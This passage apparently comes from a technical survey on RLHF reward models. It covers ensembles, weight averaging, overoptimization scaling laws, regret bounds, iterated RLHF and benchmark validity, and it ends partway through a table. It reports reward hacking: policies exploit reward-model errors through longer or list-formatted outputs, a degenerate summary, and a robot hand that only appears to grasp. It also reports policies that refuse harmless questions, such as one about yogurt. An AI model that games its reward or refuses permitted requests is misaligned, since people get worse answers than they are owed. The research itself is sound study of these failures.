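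Underspecification is a likely cause. Both responses in a training pair usually address the prompt, so a network can fit the labels without checking whether a response does. In a second test, Shen and colleagues kept the response and swapped the prompt, and the models scored 49.4%. This result is less surprising, since training doesn't make scores comparable between prompts.

Two simple fixes, replacing words with synonyms during training and averaging each score with those of very similar training examples, together raised the figure only from 53.6% to 57.3%. Training the reward model on contrasting prompts had a clearer effect on the policy. On 500 questions, raters preferred the resulting policy's answers 42.2% of the time and the original policy's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The answers became more useful but hardly more factual.

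### Ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should cancel some of them. An ensemble scores each response with every model and merges the scores. The merging method matters when one model's score is far from the others. Suppose five models all give response A a score of 2, while four give response B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 7. Averaging the scores ranks B higher, 2.2 to 2, while taking the median ranks A higher, 2 to 1.

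| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2.0 | −0.2 |

The mean favors B because of one model's score. The median ignores that outlier, and the third rule penalizes B because the models disagree. Differences in the models' prompt constants would distort the last two rules, so Eisenstein and colleagues removed those differences with a small penalty during training.

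They built ensembles of five and tested them with best-of-n sampling. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, judged how often the chosen response beat one from the supervised policy. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Reward used | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
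| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

The plain mean did best, so isolated extreme scores like the one in the example were probably not the main problem. The judge was trained on the same labels as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. But the ensembles also did better than single models when judged by PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those labels.

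In RLHF, ensembles helped most when a weak KL penalty let the policy move far from its starting point. With 770-million-parameter reward models and the weakest penalty, summaries scored 1.43 on the judge's scale after training against a single model, 1.56 with an ensemble of five models that had different fine-tuning seeds, and 2.04 with five that had different pretraining seeds. With a penalty 30 times stronger, all three scored about the same. With 3-billion-parameter models and the weakest penalty, the two kinds of ensemble scored 2.36 and 2.37, compared with 1.73 for a single model.

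An ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory and compute of a single model to score a response. Pretraining five networks takes far more compute, but a developer could get similar variety by building reward models on existing open models such as Llama and Gemma.

### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid the running cost by merging the models themselves. They fine-tune $M$ reward models from the same pretrained network, with different settings and data orders, and average each weight:

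$$\phi_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i.$$

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces one network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This works because fine-tuning from a shared starting point moves the weights only a little. Averaging unrelated networks would produce nonsense, because the same weight plays a different role in each. The method therefore can't combine models with different pretraining, which made up the most varied ensembles Eisenstein and colleagues built.

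In summarization experiments by Ramé and colleagues, a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. The AI labeler that had produced the training labels also judged these comparisons, so the result shows closer agreement with that labeler and not necessarily with people. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimization but didn't raise peak quality. Averaging two models' weights also beat averaging their scores, but Ramé and colleagues didn't train policies against larger score ensembles because of the compute required.

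A simplified model may explain why weight averaging has an advantage over score averaging. A feature that each run learns with probability $p$ gets a weight of $p$ in a score ensemble but $p^2$ after weight averaging, because weight averaging averages both the feature detector and the layer that uses it. A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps a weight of 0.81, while one that 20% of runs learn drops to 0.04. This would suppress quirks that a single run has memorized. In a test with a quarter of the training labels reversed, the weight-averaged network fit fewer of the reversed labels than the score ensemble.

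### Training more cautiously where scores vary

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan use the disagreement itself to restrain the policy. They replace the fixed strength of the KL penalty with the variance $\sigma^2$ of the ten heads' scores for each response:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\hat r$ is the average score and $\pi_0$ the starting policy. Making a response three times as probable costs 4.4 points if the variance is 4, but only a quarter as much if it is 1.

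The experiment compared 80 GPT-2 policies trained with this penalty to 80 trained with ordinary PPO, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The average result was statistically the same, but the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. In six other combinations, a prompted language model, rather than an ensemble, supplied a range of scores. The share that ended up worse fell in all six, from 48% to 41% in the weakest case and from 36% to 7% in the strongest, with no gain in the average.

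A stronger overall penalty might explain part of this. The ordinary policies had a penalty strength of 1, while the variance of the heads' scores averaged more than 4 on the benchmark responses. A policy under a heavier penalty stays closer to its starting point and has fewer chances to get worse. A comparison with policies trained at a fixed strength of 4 would show whether it matters where the penalty falls.

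The extra heads were cheap. Training the first reward model took 51 hours on four GPUs, and training the ten heads took seven more.

### Why shared errors survive

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. Suppose each model's error on a response is $b + e_i$, where $b$ is the same for all of them and $e_i$ varies independently around zero with variance $s^2$. The expected squared error of the average of $M$ models is

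$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{M}.$$

If $b$ and $s$ are both 1, this is 2 for one model and 1.2 for five, and it never falls below 1. The spread of the scores can be used to estimate $s$ but not $b$.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies trained against ensembles exploited errors shared by all the reward models. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Labelers had slightly favored both traits, so every reward model had learned to reward them. Policies trained for factual consistency instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for factual errors.

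On the helpfulness task, about half of the answers from the policy trained against the ensemble became lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, so the labels gave no clear reason to reward that format. The reward models probably extrapolated in the same direction because they shared an architecture and a source of pretraining text.

The other methods also do little to correct errors that all the models share. In Ramé and colleagues' simplified model, a bias that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps its full weight. They acknowledge that an average of models that all reward length will probably reward length too. The variance-based penalty is weakest where the heads agree, so it restrains the policy least when they all overrate the same response.

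### What agreement proves about people's preferences

Disagreement between two reward models puts a lower limit on their average error rate. When most people prefer one response in a pair and the models rank the pair in opposite ways, one of the models is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of the pairs that have a majority preference, their average error rate on those pairs is therefore at least 10%. Agreement sets no such limit, because two identical models would agree on every pair however inaccurate they were.

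Agreement between reward models is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose two models each match people's preferences on 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs and both wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58% and are right on 84% of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every pair and are right on 70%. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which case is closer to the truth, and so needs human labels for some of the pairs on which the models agree, even though the pairs on which they disagree seem more useful to label.

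Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models seem far from independent. If their errors were independent, two models with 71.4% held-out accuracy would agree about 59% of the time, but models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 78% of choices between two summaries. The comparison is rough because those summaries came from a policy rather than the preference data. Some shared errors are also harmless, since two good models both count as wrong when a labeler makes an unusual choice.

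A second reward model is most useful for finding errors in the first that it doesn't share. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that policies trained to put harmlessness first refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used to train the policies gave these refusals positive scores, while another that was not used in their training gave them negative scores. A person can easily see that the negative scores are right. If both reward models had learned to reward refusals, comparing their scores would not have revealed the problem.

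## What happens when the policy moves away from the training data

Developers train a policy against a reward model to get responses that the policy rarely produced before. The better this works, the less the new responses resemble the ones that labelers compared. Distribution shift is therefore a normal result of optimization, and it usually grows as training continues.

Optimization also moves the policy toward the reward model's mistakes. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. PPO and best-of-n sampling favor high-scoring responses in either case, so they raise the share of overrated responses along with the share of good ones.

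In the mildest case, this only makes the scores too optimistic. Suppose a response's score is its true quality $Q$ plus an independent error $E$, and both follow a normal distribution. Then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a response that scores $s$ points above average is better than average by

$$s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

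points, on average. If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores 4 points above average is really only 2 points better. That's disappointing, but a higher score still means a better response, so more optimization never hurts.

Only some kinds of reward model error can make a policy get worse while its score rises. The errors may grow as responses become less like the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model will probably keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Errors that are rare but very large can also make a policy worse while raising its score.

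### Rare errors

Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to 0.1% of the starting policy's responses, and these responses are bad. A random pair contains at least one of them with probability $1-0.999^2$, or about 0.2%. Even if the reward model ranks every such pair wrongly, its held-out accuracy falls by at most about 0.2 percentage points. On a test set of 2,000 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so a drop this small would go unnoticed.

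Best-of-n sampling picks a bad response whenever there is at least one among the n candidates, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$.

| Responses sampled | Chance of picking a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

Reinforcement learning can exploit the same error without drawing many responses to one prompt. Over a million training episodes, the number OpenAI used for summarization, the starting policy would produce about 1,000 of these bad responses. Each would earn a very high reward, so PPO would make similar responses more probable, and the policy would then be rewarded for them more often.

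### OpenAI's 2020 test with human judges

OpenAI's summarization team measured this decline in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The team trained several policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Human labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those Reddit users had written for the same posts.

Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimization, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more, but the labelers liked them less. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Halving the KL penalty coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the policy's KL divergence from 3.8 to 19. The most heavily optimized policy whose summaries the paper prints had a KL divergence of 250.

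OpenAI's web article gives an example of an over-optimized summary. A 28-year-old man had asked Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with swearing and a demand for a change of policy. Labelers would not have seen anything like it among the ordinary summaries they compared, so the reward model had not been trained to give it a low score.

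The best summaries in this test had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written summaries. This suggests the reward model was useful up to roughly the top of the range in its training data, and unreliable above it.

The team's reward models also did poorly on ordinary summaries from policies trained on human feedback, matching labelers' preferences between two of these only 62% of the time. This is partly because the summaries are close in quality, which makes them harder for people to rank too.

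### The overoptimization curves

The 2020 test covered one task and only a few policies, because each point on the curve required many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

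The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with two formulas, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization improves the score, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that gain. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Each method has its own values of both, and the starting policy's score is 0.

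The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and its height is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and its height is $\beta d$.

With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ for both methods, $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n and $\beta=0.4$ for reinforcement learning, best-of-n peaks at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, and reinforcement learning peaks at $d=4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, and solving for $n$ gives the number of samples needed to reach each row of the table.

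| KL divergence | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | About 150 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 6.25 | About 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 16 | About 24 million | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| 20 | About 1.3 billion | 0.47 | 1.79 |
| 64 | Out of reach | – | 1.35 |

In practice, best-of-n doesn't go very far past its peak because the extra sampling would take too much compute. PPO doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

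Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so policies could gain more before the decline began. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one didn't change the gold score, but four times as much new data improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

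Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If this is right, developers can use held-out loss to compare reward models trained on the same kind of data, but they still can't use it to find the point in optimization where the policy's true performance peaks.

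*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length bias can't have been the only cause.

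### What a simulated judge leaves out

A gold reward model is a network trained on a limited set of human labels. If a policy drifts into responses that the gold model also overrates, the gold score keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses falls. The gold score in a simulation can therefore peak later than people's ratings would. This is a serious concern here because the gold model and the smaller reward models were all built on GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could make the results misleading.

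The gold model's labels also lack the inconsistencies of human labels. The same 90,000 pairs labeled by humans would contain less usable information, so the reward models would presumably be worse.

The simulation also cannot detect a gap between what labelers choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand from earlier work that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, because that satisfied the people judging it. They list such mismatches as a further source of overoptimization that their experiment leaves out.

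The human results from 2020 have the same general shape as the simulated curves, so the rise and fall is not just an artifact of the gold model. But there is little reason to trust the fitted coefficients to predict when people would start to dislike a policy's responses.

### What low error on the training data can guarantee

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a reward model's low error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret for a policy optimized against it. Regret measures how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

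The idea is easiest to follow for a single prompt. Let true rewards $r$ run from 0 to 1, let $D$ be the distribution of responses in the training data, and let the learned reward $\hat r$ have a small average error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\,\big|\hat r(y)-r(y)\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a set of terrible responses has a total probability of less than $\varepsilon$ under $D$. A reward model can score these responses just above 1, score all others correctly, and stay within the permitted error. A policy that maximizes the learned reward will then produce only these terrible responses, and its regret will be close to 1.

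This argument holds only if the terrible responses are rare enough in the training data and the policy is free to concentrate on them. It proves that there is a reward model with low error that leads to disaster, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

Low regret is guaranteed if the training data cover every response well enough. If each response has a probability of at least $p$ under $D$, the regret in this example is at most $\varepsilon/p$. With ten equally common responses, an average error of 0.001 would limit the regret to 0.01. But there are about $10^{470}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so $p$ is at most $10^{-470}$ and no achievable $\varepsilon$ is small enough to make the bound useful.

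Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, approach the problem from the other side and derive an upper limit on how wrong the training objective can be. They split the error into three parts. One comes from testing the policy on a limited number of prompts and responses, and another from clipping extreme values when estimating the KL penalty. The third is the reward-shift term, which is at most

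$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D}\right)^{2}\right]}\;\times\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]}.$$

$D_\pi$ is the distribution of prompts and responses when the current policy writes the responses. The right-hand factor is the reward model's typical error on its training distribution. The left-hand factor, called the coverage coefficient, is 1 if the policy's responses are distributed like the training data, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that were rare in that data.

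For best-of-n sampling from the policy that supplied the training data, the coverage coefficient is $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$ if no two scores tie, or about 22 when n is 1,000. Suppose the earlier reward model that overrates 0.1% of responses gives them a reward of nearly 1 when they deserve 0, and scores all other responses correctly. Its typical error is then $\sqrt{0.001}$, or 0.032, and the bound on the overestimate is 0.71. Best-of-1,000 picks one of the overrated responses 63% of the time, so the actual overestimate is 0.63, close to the bound.

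The bound is much less useful for policies trained with PPO. The coverage coefficient is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and one of OpenAI's final summarization policies had a KL divergence of 18. If all the training data had come from its starting policy, the coefficient would be at least 8,000. Rewards in this theory run from 0 to 1, so the bound would be uninformative unless the reward model's typical error were below about 0.0001. People nevertheless preferred that policy's summaries to human-written ones. A large coefficient means only that the theory can't rule out a large error.

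Using the bound also requires knowing the reward model's error against the true reward, which Tang and colleagues note can't normally be determined from pairwise labels. The coefficient must also be finite, and it isn't if the policy produces anything that had no chance of appearing in the training data.

### Reward models on other people's data

How much accuracy does a reward model lose in practice when the data change? Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the datasets' original labels:

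| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH (helpfulness) | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HH (helpfulness) | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On every test set, the reward model trained on matching data was the most accurate, by 4 to 12 points. Reward model error accounts for only part of this gap. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in HH, but the labelers also followed different instructions, and GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback. A reward model that had learned one group's preferences perfectly would still be less accurate on labels from a group with different preferences.

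The study focused on weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on half of HelpSteer3's original labels and had it label the other half for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model reached 75.7% on HelpSteer3, above the smaller model's 74.0%, but only 54.4% on HH.

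Le and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a penalty that keeps the larger model's internal representations close to those it had before preference training. Accuracy on HH rose to 61.2%, about the same as with the original labels. Averaged over 24 combinations of training set and test set, labels from the small model lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and the penalty reduced that loss to 0.2. Training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even with the original labels. Better supervision on the old data would therefore have recovered only a small part of the loss.

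None of these test responses came from a policy optimized against the reward models. Le and colleagues also tested best-of-4 sampling, where the penalty improved the choice of response by about 2 points, but choosing among four candidates is very weak optimization. A heavily optimized policy could do much worse than one would expect from the table, because optimization favors responses that the reward model overrates.

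Training data can also omit behavior that even a lightly optimized policy will produce. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models for robots that had learned mostly from videos of successful behavior. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl that it had been told to avoid, and all three models gave high rewards throughout. They agreed with human rankings on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for using tools. Showing one of the models videos of real failures improved its agreement with people. Bad examples cost much more to produce for robots than for text, because robots can break things in the process.

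### What a KL penalty does and doesn't prevent

Developers can add a KL penalty without buying any labels, but it restrains good changes along with bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't raise it at any given KL divergence, so the effect was like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

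The developer also has to decide how strong the penalty should be. Finding the strength at which true quality peaks requires a measure other than the reward model's score, which keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. New human comparisons of policies trained with different penalties are one such measure.

Even with a well-chosen penalty, a rare kind of bad response can become common if the reward model overrates it. The best policy under the penalized objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. OpenAI's final summarization policies used a $\beta$ of 0.05. At that value, an extra 0.35 points of reward makes a response about 1,000 times as probable relative to the others. If a kind of bad response makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's output and scores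 0.35 points above everything else, it will make up about half the output of the optimal policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.35 means only that 59% of people would prefer the higher-scoring response, so a fairly small error in the reward model is enough to cause this. PPO usually stops well short of the optimum, which offers some protection.

The KL divergence of that policy would be only 2.8. OpenAI's final policies had moved much further, to 14 and 18, and people liked the results. The size of a policy's change therefore doesn't show whether the policy has improved. A limit strict enough to exclude the bad policy in this example would also have excluded OpenAI's good ones.

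Using an ensemble can correct some errors that a KL penalty lets through, but not the ones that all its members share.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

The more direct remedy is to collect new preference labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. This is an efficient way to find errors because optimization makes responses that the reward model overrates more common. If a bad kind of response makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's output, a random sample of 100 responses will probably contain none. Once optimization raises that share to half, about 50 of the 100 will be bad, and labelers will almost certainly notice.

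Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that if a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score is $\beta d\log k$ higher than if it covers the same distance in a single round. This implies that each round adds the same amount if it runs until the gold score peaks. With the illustrative coefficients for reinforcement learning, one such round raises the score by 1.79 and four raise it by 7.2. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over several rounds.

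Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of human judges, labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. Most of the reward models had 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the gold score improved. But most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

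The first round's policy did well at first, but its gold score then collapsed, turning negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive score even beyond that divergence. This held whether the reward model was trained on the newest 1,000 pairs, a mixture of the same size drawn from all rounds, or all 4,000 pairs.

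Using all the pairs worked best. The runs that used only the newest pairs show that fresh labels help even when the amount of training data stays the same. It's harder to say how much of the remaining advantage came from covering several policies and how much from having four times the data. Training a reward model on 4,000 pairs from the starting policy would have helped separate the two effects, but Wolf and colleagues don't report doing this. Extra data may matter more than usual here, since 1,000 pairs is fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much.

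The choice of starting policy for each round also made a large difference. Restarting from the supervised policy was the most reliable option. Continuing from the previous round's policy carried over any damage. Policies trained this way over-optimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even with new reward models. Their outputs had become so uniform that further training could do little to improve them. Starting from a blend of the earlier policies' weights gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

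Restarting discards the computation used to train earlier policies. OpenAI needed about 320 GPU-days to train its 6.7-billion-parameter summarization policy, so four rounds at that scale would take nearly 1,300. Each round also needs new labels, and training the reward model on all the labels collected so far takes longer every time. When the labels come from people, vendors' lead times add to the delay.

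New labels can't correct an error that labelers don't notice. If confident wrong answers impress labelers, collecting more comparisons of such answers will only confirm the reward model's mistake. This problem couldn't arise in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, because the gold model that supplied the labels also defined what counted as good.

The choice of pairs also matters. If every response from the new policy has the same fault, the reward model can't learn to penalize that fault by comparing two of them, because both responses have it. OpenAI's team labeled more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from the same optimized policy, but they also paired optimized summaries with human-written ones and with summaries from the supervised model. In those mixed pairs, labelers could reject a fault that all the optimized summaries shared.

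## How well benchmark accuracy predicts useful reward models

Developers often have several reward models and can't afford to train a policy against each one and collect human judgments of the results. Most instead compare the models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more responses, one labeled as the best. The reward model scores the responses, and its benchmark accuracy is the share of prompts on which the labeled response gets the highest score. Held-out accuracy is calculated the same way, but held-out pairs usually come from a developer's own data, whereas anyone can run a public benchmark on any reward model.

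### Human votes and correct answers

Some benchmarks take their labels from human votes, and others from a check of which response is correct. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with a separate part for each. The human-preference part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 language models. The correctness part uses questions from five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and following instructions, with answers checked by a program or against an answer key.

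A reward model that scores well on correctness does not necessarily predict human preferences well. People also judge answers on tone, detail and format, and many prompts have no correct answer. In PPE, a rule that always picks the longer answer matched 59.8% of the human votes but 46% of the correctness labels. Llama-3-OffsetBias, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, had the second-highest correctness score of those tested, at 64%, but matched 59.1% of the votes, slightly fewer than the length rule.

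RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, mostly tests correctness. Its roughly 3,000 pairs of answers cover chat, safety and reasoning, and some pair working code with buggy code. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six parts. For the instruction-following part, a program checks constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". For factuality, two language models must agree on whether an answer is accurate. Malik and colleagues chose labels of this kind because they considered human preferences too subjective to set as a target.

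The safety parts of a benchmark are harder to mark right or wrong because companies have different rules about what a model should refuse. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models that follow these rules are specific to the organization that built them, so a general benchmark can't compare them fairly. A reward model could follow its maker's rules perfectly and still lose points for rewarding a refusal that the benchmark counts as wrong.

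### Scores above 90 on RewardBench

By 2025, many reward models scored over 90% on RewardBench, which made it hard to tell them apart by their scores. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. Scores were positively correlated overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the other benchmarks could rise, fall or stay the same. The table shows some of the models they tested, including two LLM judges.

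| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (v0.2) | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 71.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 84.2 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
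| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 85.8 |

The first four models all scored over 90 on RewardBench and between 60 and 65 on human votes. Skywork's smallest new model, which has less than a hundredth of INF-ORM's parameters, scored about 10 points lower than INF-ORM on RewardBench but slightly higher on the votes.

Disagreement between voters limits how accurately any model can predict their votes, but it can't explain why the older models scored only in the low 60s, because one of Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter models reached 77.3% on the same votes. This reasoning fails if some of the test votes leaked into the newer model's training data, a risk that Frick and colleagues acknowledge for their benchmark.

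Part of the problem was a lack of variety among the top models on RewardBench. Of the top 20, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Malik and colleagues also found signs that developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained.

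RewardBench 2 gives lower scores partly because of its format. In most of it, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are two responses. If a model ranks the correct response above any one wrong response 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it ranks the correct response above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% in the original format and 90.1% in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which split the questions into pairs and left out the part with several right answers.

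The gap between correctness and human votes persisted in stronger models. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 92.6% on the RewardBench 2 pairs and 64.7% on PPE's human votes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.0% on the RewardBench 2 pairs, slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but matched only 62.7% of the votes, compared with 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### RewardBench 2, best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predict how well they work in practice. For best-of-n sampling, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy from the Allen Institute for AI, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests, then had 113 reward models each pick the best response. The linear correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

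This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model finds correct answers. It is much weaker evidence about preferences, because six of the seven tests also have checkable answers. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, and a high correlation is easier to get across that range than among the few best models a developer is likely to consider.

In one experiment, researchers used PPO to train the same policy against each of 17 reward models. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data had reached 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results. Above a modest minimum, a higher RewardBench 2 score made little difference, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO level.

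This comparison may hide some differences between reward models because it uses only the best policy checkpoint from each reward model's runs, across a range of training settings. If a policy peaked early and then collapsed, only the peak counted. A developer who doesn't know when to stop training would see larger differences than the comparison shows.

Results dropped sharply when the reward model and policy came from different lineages. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but had different post-training. Reward models built on the Instruct version often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even when they scored among the highest on RewardBench 2. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't eliminate the drop. Performance also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO, although lineage had the stronger effect. All 17 reward models used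 the policy's tokenizer, so the experiment didn't test more distant pairings, such as a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. This makes a public leaderboard much less convenient, because the developer has to train a new reward model whose score nobody has measured.

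### Human votes on the trained policies

Frick and colleagues tested the link to human preferences more directly. They used each of nine popular, high-scoring reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labelled the response that the reward model scored highest as preferred and a randomly chosen response as rejected, then trained that reward model's copy on these pairs with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

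| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE human votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
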